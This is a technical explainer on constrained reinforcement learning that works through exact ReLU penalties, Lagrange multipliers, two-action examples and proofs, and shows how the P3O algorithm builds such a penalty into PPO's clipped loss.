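# Exact penalties for constrained policy optimization with PPO-style objectives

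## What does it mean to train a policy under a cost limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behavior that earns more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and a limit that the cost must stay under. One way to train under such a limit is to replace it with a penalty subtracted from the objective. In general, the new problem has a different solution from the original. A penalty is *exact* when some finite strength of it makes the two solutions the same. Optimization theorists have known about exact penalties for decades, and *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied one to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, P3O, modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used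 training method. An exact penalty is useful because a simpler one fails, even in a problem with only two actions.

### Reward, cost and limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for this kind of research. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal area on a cluttered floor. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, so it does better by moving quickly. Some patches of the floor are hazards, circles that the robot can move straight through. For every time step the robot spends inside one, the simulator reports a cost of 1, separately from the reward.

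The robot's *policy*, written π, is its rule for acting: in each state (roughly, what its sensors show) the policy gives a probability to every available action. To score a policy, run it from the start, add up the rewards while discounting later ones by a factor γ below 1 per step, and average over many runs. The result is the return J_R. The same sum over costs is the cost return J_C. The designer picks a cost limit d, and the task becomes:

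maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, cost and limit make up a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A policy is feasible if its cost return is at or below the limit, and strictly feasible if it is below the limit. The violation is the amount by which the cost return exceeds the limit, max(0, J_C − d). A CMDP can have several costs with a limit on each, but one is enough to explain the method.

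The limit applies to a policy's average cost across episodes. Ray and colleagues sum costs over each episode without discounting, so under a limit of 25 they would count a robot as feasible if it spent 10 steps in hazards in one episode and 40 in the next. Some stricter versions cap the probability of a bad episode or set a separate limit for each state, but P3O uses the average. The definition also doesn't specify when the limit has to hold. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) distinguish safe exploration, where every policy used during training must respect the limit, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must. Safe convergence, the weaker requirement, suits training in simulation, and they also apply it to fine-tuning language models for harmlessness.

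A cost limit lets the designer specify an acceptable level of hazard instead of choosing a penalty to subtract from the reward for each hazard. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), Ray and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure has to find the fine that produces it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired safety level before running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that each penalty strength defines a different decision process, and that no theory connects that strength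 to the resulting safety.

These objections are about how hard it is to find the right number. Sometimes there is no right number to find.

### A problem with two actions

Suppose there is one state and each episode is a single decision. The safe action has reward 1 and cost 0. The risky action has reward 3 and cost 1. The limit is 0.25. A policy is then just one number, the probability p of taking the risky action, and

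J_R = 1 + 2p, J_C = p.

Return rises with p, so the best feasible policy sets p to 0.25, the highest value the cost limit allows, and has a return of 1.5. Always taking the safe action would give a return of only 1, while always taking the risky one would give 3 but incur four times the allowed cost.

The optimum here is a biased coin flip. Without constraints, a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, but under a cost limit the best policy may have to randomize. Csaba Szepesvári explains why in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and credits the result to Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs.

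### How PPO changes a policy

Anyone can solve the two-action problem by inspection. For the robot, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and the trainer can learn only from a batch of recorded runs. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch with the current policy and making several passes of gradient ascent over that batch.

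PPO needs an estimate of each recorded action's *advantage*, which is how much more reward the action brings than the current policy's average in that state. If the current policy in the two-action problem has p = 0.5, its average reward is 2, so the reward advantage A_R is +1 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. The cost advantage A_C is defined the same way with cost in place of reward, so a positive value means the action is worse than average. The policy's average cost is 0.5, so A_C is +0.5 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one.

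PPO also uses the *ratio* r, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If p moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the risky action and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the safe one.

Averaging r·A_R over the old data estimates how much the new policy would gain. Here that gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2, which is exactly the rise in return from 2 to 2.2. It is exact only because there is one state. A robot with a new policy also ends up in different places, and the old batch over-represents the places where the old policy went, so the estimate gets worse as the two policies move apart. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximize a clipped version:

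L(θ) = E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

E is the average over the batch, A is the advantage (A_R in ordinary PPO), and clip replaces any ratio outside [1 − ε, 1 + ε] with the nearer endpoint. A typical ε is 0.2.

When the advantage is positive, making the action more likely raises its term until the ratio reaches 1 + ε, after which the term is flat. When the advantage is negative, making the action *less* likely raises the term until the ratio falls to 1 − ε, and then it is flat too. But if a good action becomes less likely or a bad one more likely, the term falls by the full amount, with no clipping. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the expression inside the average reduces to min(r·A, A + ε|A|), so clipping caps the term from above but not from below. Starting from p = 0.5, the terms for both actions reach their caps at p = 0.6. Going on to 0.7 adds nothing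 to the clipped objective, while moving from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it by the full 0.4.

A flat objective removes the incentive to go further, but it does not hold the policy in place. For a single sample with a fixed advantage, as Liu points out, every ratio past the ceiling is equally good. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial for practitioners, the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and the tutorial's code stops an update early when the average divergence between the two passes a threshold. Clipping does help a lot in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on the size of the change. (One task, in which the unclipped version did far worse than random, pulled that second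 average below zero.)

None of this involves a cost limit. PPO climbs whatever reward it has.

### The price of the limit

One way to account for the limit is to work out how much return an extra unit of allowed cost would add. In the two-action problem, the best return under a limit d (between 0 and 1) is 1 + 2d. Relaxing the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best return from 1.50 to 1.52, a rate of 2 units of return per unit of allowed cost. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ. It would be zero if the limit were so loose that relaxing it further didn't raise the best return.

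The multiplier appears in a function called the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Lagrangian methods look for the policy that maximizes this quantity when λ ≥ 0 is chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers the quantity without bound. For a feasible policy, the minimum occurs at λ = 0, where the quantity equals the plain return. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the constrained optimum. Many algorithms search for it by adjusting λ during training instead of using a fixed penalty.

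There is a tempting shortcut: pick a price β and freeze it. The term with d is then a constant that no policy can affect, and what remains is J_R − βJ_C. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write out the consequence, which is that a Lagrangian with frozen multipliers is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reweighted reward. PPO could run on it without any change. In the two-action problem the frozen-price objective is

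1 + 2p − βp = 1 + (2 − β)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end or the other.

| Price β | Objective | Best p | Return | Cost (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 + 0.1p | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | any | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 2.1 | 1 − 0.1p | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When β is below 2, the best p is 1, so the agent always takes the risk and exceeds the limit. When β is above 2, the best p is 0, so the agent never takes the risk and gives up a third of the return it could have had. At exactly β = 2, the true multiplier, every policy scores the same, so the objective doesn't favor the correct p = 0.25 over p = 0.9. Clipping does not help, because it changes how far each update goes but not where the maximum is.

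The problem extends beyond this small example. Szepesvári argues that fixing the multiplier on cost turns the CMDP into an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If no deterministic policy solves the CMDP, then maximizing the penalized reward cannot be enough to find one that does. With finitely many states and actions, return and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the graph of best return against allowed cost is made of straight segments. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A fixed multiplier selects either a single corner or a whole segment of tied policies. A designer who chooses a cost limit for safety has no reason to expect it to fall on a corner.

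Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example closer to a real task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing among the allowed moves with equal probability at every step solves the task. Each of the three locations has its own reward, but no fixed weighting of these rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirements.

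The problem can be worse with neural networks, because their trade-off curves may not be convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x staying below a limit between 0 and 1. With a fixed coefficient c on sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for c below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 for c above 1, which over-satisfies it. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, but neither is the correct answer, whereas in the two-action problem the correct answer was among the tied solutions.

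A fixed penalty coefficient does work when each additional unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. Ramirez and colleagues prove this for convex problems. When the coefficient equals the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained optimum also optimizes the penalized objective, and under strict convexity it is the only solution that does. But someone still has to find the multiplier. In their example of a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters at zero, a bisection search over the coefficient took seven full training runs to get close enough.

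They criticize penalties on the cost itself and explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the violation. In the two-action problem, such a penalty would apply only to cost above 0.25. Could one fixed, finite penalty weight then hold p at exactly 0.25?

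## Why can a finite penalty give exactly the constrained optimum?

It can, for any weight above 2. Suppose the agent pays κ for each unit of cost above 0.25 and nothing for cost below it. In the two-action problem the objective is then

1 + 2p − κ·max(0, p − 0.25).

Up to p = 0.25 there is no penalty, and the objective rises by 2 per unit of p. Beyond 0.25, the return still rises by 2 per unit, but the penalty subtracts κ, so the net slope is 2 − κ. With κ = 3, the objective rises to 1.5 at p = 0.25 and then falls. The peak stays at p = 0.25 for any κ above 2, whether 2.1 or 1,000. A fixed multiplier on all cost drove p to 0 once the multiplier exceeded 2, because it also penalized cost that the limit allows.

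Machine learning researchers call the function max(0, x) a ReLU, so this is a ReLU penalty. It is usually called the ℓ1 penalty in the optimization literature.

### Why the penalty needs a kink

The ReLU penalty has a corner at the limit, which is awkward for methods that follow gradients. Squaring the violation removes the corner. *Implementing a smooth exact penalty function* (2019) traces this quadratic penalty to Richard Courant in 1943. With strength ρ, the objective is

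1 + 2p − (ρ/2)·max(0, p − 0.25)².

Past the limit of p = 0.25, the slope of the objective with a quadratic penalty is 2 − ρ(p − 0.25), which reaches zero at p = 0.25 + 2/ρ. With ρ = 20, the best p is 0.35, which is 40% over the limit. Raising ρ to 200 lowers the best p to 0.26, but no finite ρ brings it to 0.25.

A logarithmic barrier has the opposite fault. It adds t·log(0.25 − p) to the return, a term that falls to minus infinity as p approaches the limit from below. The slope becomes 2 − t/(0.25 − p), so the best p is 0.25 − t/2. With t = 0.1, the agent stops at 0.20 and gives up some of the return the limit allows. The barrier is also undefined for infeasible policies, so training must start from a feasible one.

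| Penalty | Best p | Example | Return (optimum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, factor κ | 0.25 for every κ above 2 | κ = 3: p = 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic, strength ρ | 0.25 + 2/ρ | ρ = 20: p = 0.35 | 1.7, over the limit |
| Log barrier, weight t | 0.25 − t/2 | t = 0.1: p = 0.20 | 1.4 |

(The quadratic formula holds for ρ above 8/3 and the barrier formula for t below 0.5. Outside those ranges the best p is 1 and 0 respectively.)

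The differences in the table come from the penalties' slopes. At the constrained optimum, the return is still rising at 2 per unit of p, and only the limit keeps the agent from increasing p further. For a penalty to stop the agent at the same point, its slope must pass 2 exactly there. The ReLU penalty's slope jumps from 0 to κ at the limit, so it passes 2 there for any κ larger than 2. The quadratic penalty's slope is 0 at the limit and grows gradually, so it reaches 2 only after a violation of 2/ρ. The barrier's slope reaches 2 before the limit, so the agent stops short of the constrained optimum.

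*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) explains why no smooth penalty on the violation can give exactly the constrained optimum with a finite penalty factor. A penalty term is zero at every feasible point and positive everywhere else, so it is at its minimum at the constrained optimum. If the term is smooth, its slope there must be zero. Multiplying that slope by a large factor still gives zero, so the penalty cannot offset a return that is still rising at the limit. The exception is a limit that does not reduce the achievable return, because the best policy would satisfy it anyway.

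The penalty doesn't have to be linear in the violation. In *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, Han and Mangasarian (1979) proved their results for any function of the violation that is zero at zero and positive elsewhere, with a positive, finite slope at zero. The violation plus its square qualifies, but the square alone does not because its slope at zero is zero. The slope at zero affects how large the penalty factor must be, so if the slope is 2 instead of 1, half the penalty factor is enough.

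Both penalty shapes create computational difficulties. The quadratic penalty requires solving a sequence of problems with ever larger ρ, and *Implementing a smooth exact penalty function* notes that these become harder to solve as ρ grows. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, describes a long controversy over whether algorithms should use functions like the ReLU penalty at all, since their corners can prevent fast convergence close to the solution. Other researchers have kept a squared violation and used a multiplier to supply the missing slope. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a quadratic term to the objective but keep the constraint and its multiplier. The added term and its gradient vanish at feasible points, so the candidate solutions do not change.

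### Where the idea came from

Burke traces exact penalties to linear programming, where the objective and constraints are all linear. Solving a linear program requires a feasible starting point, and finding one can itself be difficult. The "big-M" method avoids this by adding artificial variables that absorb any constraint violation, and penalizing each one in the objective with a large coefficient M. Burke's earliest reference for the method is a 1953 textbook by Charnes, Cooper and Henderson. If M is large enough, the artificial variables are all zero at the solution and the original constraints hold.

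I. I. Eremin in 1966 and Willard Zangwill in 1967 extended this to nonlinear problems. Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* turned a constrained problem into a sequence of unconstrained ones, and found that in the concave case one unconstrained maximization is enough, or at most a finite number. According to Burke, Eremin's result already had the modern form, with a threshold set by the size of the Lagrange multipliers. Tomasz Pietrzykowski dealt with nonconvex problems in 1969. *Nonsmooth exact penalty methods for equality-constrained optimization* (2024) credits Pietrzykowski with first reporting the advantage of a nonsmooth penalty, but Burke's more detailed chronology places Eremin and Zangwill earlier, for convex problems.

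Later work mostly weakened the assumptions. Pietrzykowski had required the gradients of all active constraints to be linearly independent, and Han and Mangasarian replaced this with a milder condition. The standard modern account is in Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, which Milosevic and colleagues cite when they apply the theorem to PPO.

### The theorem and its proof

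Suppose that the return J_R is concave and the cost return J_C is convex, so that a blend of two policies has at least their average return and at most their average cost. Suppose also that some policy is strictly feasible, and let π* be a best feasible policy. Then there is a finite multiplier λ such that, for every κ > λ, the policies that maximize

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

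A finite CMDP satisfies the first assumption because its return and cost are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. We can blend two policies by flipping a coin before each episode to choose which one to follow.

The proof starts with v(c), the best return achievable when cost is at most c, so v(d) = J_R(π*). An equal blend of the best policies for two different limits has a cost no higher than the average of the limits and a return at least as high as the average of the two best returns. Therefore v at the midpoint of the two limits is at least the average of its values at those limits, which means v is concave. It also never decreases as c increases, because any policy that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one.

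A concave curve lies below its tangents. Because some policy is strictly feasible, the curve extends to both sides of d, so it cannot be vertical there, and some line of finite slope λ ≥ 0 touches it at d and stays on or above it everywhere. That slope is the Lagrange multiplier. Every policy π has a return of at most v(J_C(π)), so

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π*) + λ(J_C(π) − d).

This tangent bound does most of the work. It means that going over the limit can gain at most λ per unit of cost.

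Substituting π* into the bound cancels the returns and leaves 0 ≤ λ(J_C(π*) − d). Because π* is feasible, J_C(π*) − d is at most zero, so the product cannot be positive and must equal zero. Therefore either J_C(π*) = d or λ = 0, which is known as complementary slackness. The Lagrangian at π* then equals the plain return J_R(π*), so the tangent bound means that π* maximizes the Lagrangian over all policies, feasible or not.

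Finally, take any infeasible policy π and any κ > λ. Its violation J_C(π) − d is positive, so

J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*).

The strict inequality holds because κ is larger than λ, and the other inequality is the tangent bound. The penalty is zero for every feasible policy, including π*, so a feasible policy's penalized objective equals its return. So π* scores J_R(π*) on the penalized objective, and no infeasible policy can match it. The maximizers of the penalized objective are therefore exactly the feasible policies with the highest return. Milosevic and colleagues prove their version with the same chain of inequalities.

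In the two-action problem, the multiplier is λ = 2. With κ = 3 and p = 0.65, the return is 2.3 and the violation is 0.4, so the penalized score is 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1. With κ = λ = 2, the score would be 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5, which equals the return of the constrained optimum.

The tangent bound also limits how large λ can be. Apply it to a strictly feasible policy π_s and rearrange:

λ ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_s)) / (d − J_C(π_s)).

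For the policy that always takes the safe action, this gives 0.5/0.25 = 2, which happens to be the exact multiplier. Mangasarian (1983) derived this bound in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* and compared it with Zangwill's original threshold, which has an extra 1 in the numerator. In the two-action problem, Zangwill's formula gives 1.5/0.25 = 6, so a factor just above 6 would suffice but would be three times as large as necessary.

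Mangasarian also showed that exact penalties do not require strict feasibility when the constraints are linear. In a finite CMDP, this is because the curve is made of straight segments, so the slope just to the right of its left end is finite, even though the limit there equals the lowest cost any policy can achieve.

### When the factor equals the multiplier

When κ = 2 in the two-action problem, the objective beyond the limit is 1 + 2p − 2(p − 0.25) = 1.5 for every p. Every p from 0.25 to 1 is therefore optimal, including p = 1, the policy that always takes the risk. The constrained optimum, p = 0.25, is still a maximizer, but an optimizer may return any of the others instead.

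The constrained optimum maximizes the penalized objective if κ ≥ λ, and only constrained optima maximize it if κ > λ. Burke's theorem for convex problems states these two claims separately, with a weak inequality for the first and a strict one for the second, and so does Mangasarian's. In their theorem for P3O, Zhang and colleagues assume only κ ≥ λ but claim that the constrained and penalized problems have the same solution set, which is false in the example above. Milosevic and colleagues make the same mistake in their main text, but they state and prove the strict version in their appendix. The mistake hardly matters in practice, because any κ above λ makes the two solution sets the same.

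A penalty coefficient equal to the Lagrange multiplier is enough in some problems. If each extra unit of cost adds strictly less return than the one before, the curve v bends away from its tangent immediately, so no infeasible policy ties with π*. But ties should be expected along a straight segment of a finite CMDP's curve.

A corner between two segments has a range of tangents, and so a range of multipliers. Suppose the two-action problem had a third, reckless action with reward 4 and cost 3, and the limit were 1. The curve has slope 2 to the left of the limit and 0.5 to the right, so every λ from 0.5 to 2 is a valid multiplier. The penalty applies only to cost above the limit, so only the slope to the right matters, and any κ above 0.5 is enough. This is why Burke's theorem uses the smallest multiplier.

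### Several limits at once

With several costs, the usual penalty adds up the violations and multiplies the sum by a single κ. The tangent line becomes a plane with one slope λ_i for each cost, and the bound becomes

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π*) + Σ λ_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i) ≤ J_R(π*) + Σ λ_i · violation_i.

The last step holds because a cost below its limit adds a negative amount or zero to the middle expression and zero to the right-hand one. If κ is above every λ_i, the penalty for any infeasible policy is larger than any increase in return it can achieve, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

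Suppose two limits have multipliers 2 and 5, and the penalty factor κ is 3. Exceeding the first limit adds more to the penalty than to the return, so the agent has no incentive to do it. Exceeding the second by a small amount raises the return by about 5 per unit and the penalty by only 3, so the agent does it. A factor above 5 prevents both violations. This is much larger than necessary for the first limit, but it doesn't change the optimum, because the penalty is zero when neither limit is exceeded.

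The largest-multiplier rule applies when the penalty sums the violations. If the penalty applied only to the largest violation, the agent could exceed both limits by the same amount and be penalized for only one. It would gain about 7 per unit, so κ would have to exceed the sum of the multipliers. Han and Mangasarian give the general rule that, when violations are measured with any norm (a consistent notion of a vector's length), κ must exceed the dual norm of the multipliers. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the threshold in this example would be √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. If each constraint has its own penalty factor, each factor has to exceed only that constraint's multiplier.

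### The threshold without convexity

The tangent bound needed concavity, but a threshold can be written down without it. An infeasible policy beats π* on the penalized objective if its extra return is greater than κ times its violation. To rule this out for every infeasible policy, κ has to be at least

κ̄ = sup over infeasible π of (J_R(π) − J_R(π*)) / violation(π),

or zero if that supremum is negative. This is the exactness threshold, the best exchange rate between return and violation that any policy offers. If κ is above it, no infeasible policy can even tie. In the two-action problem the ratio is (2p − 0.5)/(p − 0.25), which is 2 for every p above the limit.

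The formula is simple but hard to use, since it requires the answer to the constrained problem and a search over all the policies that violate the limit. Something weaker is much easier to verify. If a policy maximizes the penalized objective and turns out to be feasible, then it solves the constrained problem, whatever κ was. Every feasible competitor has a penalized score equal to its return, and the maximizer has beaten or tied with all of them. Dolgopolik notes the local version of this, in which "maximizes" means "is at least as good as its neighbors." So a factor that is too small gives itself away through an infeasible solution, provided that the optimizer really has found the maximum and the cost measurement is accurate. (At κ = κ̄ there may be both kinds of solution.)

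#### When no finite factor is enough

The threshold can be infinite. Suppose a robot chooses twice whether to take a risk and cannot tell the two occasions apart, so its policy is one number x, the probability of taking the risk each time. Each risk earns a reward of 1, and only taking both incurs a cost of 1. The return is 2x and the cost return is x². If the cost limit is 0, the only feasible policy is x = 0, with a return of 0.

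The exchange rate for a small x is 2x/x² = 2/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks. With a ReLU penalty the objective is 2x − κx², which is largest at x = 1/κ for any κ of at least 1. At κ = 100 the robot takes the risk with probability 1% on each occasion, and its cost return is 0.0001. This is close to the limit of 0, but no finite κ reaches it. The return is linear and the cost is convex, so the only assumption of the theorem that fails is strict feasibility, because no policy has a cost below 0. The best return under a limit c is 2√c, which has infinite slope at c = 0.

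A problem is *calm* at a solution if relaxing the limits slightly can improve the best nearby value by at most some fixed multiple of the relaxation. Burke proved that a finite exact factor exists locally if and only if the problem is calm. The problem is calm with a given multiple exactly when the solution is a local optimum of the penalized objective for every factor at or above that multiple. *Smooth Exact Penalty Functions* (2018) relates this local condition to a global one by showing that, over a compact set of candidates, the optimal value is calm only if the problem is calm at every global optimum.

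When returns are bounded, only policies just over the limit can make the threshold infinite. For example, if no policy's return is more than 10 above that of π*, then policies with a violation of at least 0.1 have exchange rates of at most 100.

Calmness also rarely fails. Burke cites a result by F. H. Clarke that, under mild conditions, the problem is calm for almost every small change to the limits. In the robot example, raising the limit from 0 to 0.01 is enough. The best feasible x is then 0.1, the slope of the curve there is 10, and any κ above 10 gives the exact answer. Calmness can fail when the limit is set at the lowest cost that a policy can achieve, and a designer who wants no accidents may well choose that limit.

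For nonconvex problems, Han and Mangasarian give a condition to check at the solution. With only inequality limits, it requires a single direction that lowers every active constraint function at a nonzero rate. If the condition holds at a strict local solution, some finite penalty factor makes that solution a local optimum of the penalized objective. The robot example with a zero limit does not meet this condition, because the slope of x² at x = 0 is zero.

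#### Local and global exactness

In a convex problem, every local optimum of the penalized objective is also global, so a guarantee about local optima covers global ones too. In a nonconvex problem, the distinction can matter a lot. For example, if the two-action problem is changed so that consistent risk-taking pays a bonus, the return becomes 1 + 2p + 4·violation². The best feasible p is still 0.25, with a return of 1.5. The extra return per unit of violation is close to 2 just over the limit, but it rises to 5 at p = 1, where the violation is 0.75.

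A penalty factor of 3 therefore makes the constrained optimum a local maximum but not the global one. As p increases from 0.25, the penalized objective falls until p = 0.375, then rises to 3 at p = 1, twice the score of the constrained optimum. Gradient ascent from p = 0.3 ends at the limit, p = 0.25, while gradient ascent from p = 0.5 ends at p = 1, where the agent always takes the risk. The constrained optimum is the best policy overall only if the factor is above 5.

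Dolgopolik's local threshold is the same ratio as κ̄, but taken only over infeasible policies arbitrarily close to the solution. The solution is a local optimum of the penalized objective if κ is above this threshold, but not if κ is below it. At the threshold, it may or may not be one. In the example with the bonus, the solution is not even a local optimum at κ = 2, because the exchange rate is slightly above 2 for every small violation.

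A return curve like this one cannot arise if the agent can choose between policies by coin flip, because mixing the policies at p = 0.25 and p = 1 would do better than the policies in between. It can arise when the available policies are restricted, as they are for a neural network.

### A penalty inside each step

Most algorithms take several steps to maximize a penalized objective. Roger Fletcher used the ℓ1 penalty with a trust region, a small neighborhood of the current point in which simple approximations to the objective and constraints are reliable. Each step starts from the previous result and optimizes the penalized approximation within that neighborhood. Burke (1992) wrote in *A Robust Trust Region Method for Constrained Nonlinear Programming Problems* that most of the trust-region algorithms published for constrained problems up to then derived from Fletcher's work.

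The penalty is useful in practice because the penalized step always has a solution, even when no policy within reach is feasible. Suppose p is currently 0.8 in the two-action problem and one step can change it by at most 0.1. No policy from 0.7 to 0.9 is feasible, so a step that had to satisfy the limit would have no solution. With κ = 3, the penalized objective falls by 1 per unit of p above the limit, so the best reachable policy is p = 0.7. Repeating the step lowers p to 0.3 and then to 0.25, where it stays.

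Burke points out that these methods work only when one can estimate the size of the multipliers reasonably well, because the penalty factor must exceed them. P3O has the same structure but uses PPO's clipping instead of the trust region.

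## How does P3O build the penalty into PPO's clipped loss?

P3O adds a ReLU penalty to PPO's loss, so that an update also lowers cost when the cost is over the limit. (Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization and Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization are unrelated methods also called P3O.) The penalty depends on the new policy's cost return, but the agent has data only from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from an exact formula for the new policy's cost return and approximate it twice, so that they can estimate the result from the recorded data.

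### Predicting a new policy's cost

Let π_k be the current policy and π any other. Then

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C] / (1 − γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under π_k, and the average is over the states that π visits and the actions that π takes there. The same identity holds for return, with A_R in place of A_C. Sham Kakade and John Langford published it in 2002. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built an earlier CMDP algorithm, CPO, on it. The division by 1 − γ turns an average per step into a discounted total, because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

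For example, suppose a robot chooses between an open route and a cluttered one. On the cluttered route it makes a second choice, whether to cut through a hazard at a cost of 1. The current policy takes the cluttered route 10% of the time and then cuts through half the time, so its expected cost is 0.05. A new policy takes the cluttered route 90% of the time and always cuts through, for an expected cost of 0.9. (Leave out discounting here, and add up the two steps instead of averaging them.)

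Under the current policy, the expected cost is 0.5 after taking the cluttered route and 0.05 on average, so the cluttered route has a cost advantage of 0.45. The open route has a cost advantage of −0.05, and cutting through has one of 0.5. The new policy's first choice contributes 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4. The new policy reaches the second choice 90% of the time, which contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is 0.85, which equals the difference between the new policy's expected cost of 0.9 and the current policy's 0.05.

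Zhang and colleagues use the identity to restate the task as one of finding the π that maximizes E[A_R] subject to

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

This problem is still the whole CMDP, because the current policy π_k is only a reference point and any other choice would give the same solution. The P3O paper states as a proposition that the solution always satisfies the limit and never has a lower return than π_k. The claim about return is guaranteed only if π_k is feasible. In the two-action problem, an infeasible current policy with p = 0.8 has a return of 2.6, while the best feasible policy has a return of only 1.5.

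The recorded actions come from π_k, not from π, so the next step weights each one by the ratio r. Multiplying the constraint by 1 − γ and changing the sign of the objective, since training software minimizes losses, gives

minimize E[−r·A_R] subject to E[r·A_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ 0.

Both the return and the cost are now on a per-step scale. Because they shrink by the same factor, the Lagrange multiplier doesn't change.

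### The penalty and the borrowed states

P3O now moves the constraint into the objective:

minimize E[−r·A_R] + κ·max(0, E[r·A_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d)).

By Theorem 1 in the P3O paper, the constrained and penalized problems have the same set of optimal solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, where each cost has its own multiplier. The proof is the one from the previous section, where κ had to be strictly larger than the multiplier.

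The agent still cannot compute this objective, because both averages are over states that the new policy would visit. Zhang and colleagues instead average over the states that π_k visited. As in PPO, the ratio corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the change in which states are visited. In the recorded data for the two-route example, the agent reaches the second choice only 10% of the time, so that choice contributes 0.05 to the predicted cost instead of 0.45. The predicted cost of the new policy is then 0.5, but its true cost is 0.9. Under a limit of 0.6, the policy would appear feasible even though its true cost is 50% over the limit.

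Theorem 2 bounds this error in terms of how far the policy has moved. Let δ be the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's, taken over the states in the old data. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Let m be the number of cost limits. The error is then of order κm√δ, and the proof gives the explicit bound

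error ≤ (1 + κm) · γ · A_max · √(2δ) / (1 − γ).

A_max is the largest absolute value that the advantage, averaged over the new policy's actions, takes in any state, for the reward or any cost. The 1 in the first bracket comes from the reward term and κm from the penalties. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the bound that κ has to be finite, because an infinite factor would leave the error uncontrolled, and that each update has to stay close to the last policy.

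Theorem 2's bound is very loose at the settings used in the experiments. With κ = 20, one cost, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 294 A_max. Each average lies between −A_max and A_max whichever states it uses, so changing the states can move it by at most 2A_max. The total error therefore cannot exceed 42 A_max, even without the theorem. Theorem 2 gives a tighter limit only when δ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the divergence that the experiments allow. The theorem is better evidence that the possible error grows with κ and step size than of how large the error is.

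CPO enforces the limit as a hard constraint but has the same problem, because it also estimates cost from the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove only that an update exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)·γ·A_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is here taken over the cost alone.

### Why the cost term takes a maximum

To keep updates small, P3O clips both the reward term and the cost term. Writing clip(r) for the ratio limited to [1 − ε, 1 + ε], the final loss for one cost is

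L = L_R + κ·max(0, L_C), with

L_R = −E[min(r·A_R, clip(r)·A_R)]

L_C = E[max(r·A_C, clip(r)·A_C)] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

L_R is PPO's clipped objective with its sign changed. Schulman and colleagues describe that objective as a pessimistic bound, because it is never higher than the unclipped estimate. Higher cost is worse, so the pessimistic choice for cost is the larger of the clipped and unclipped values.

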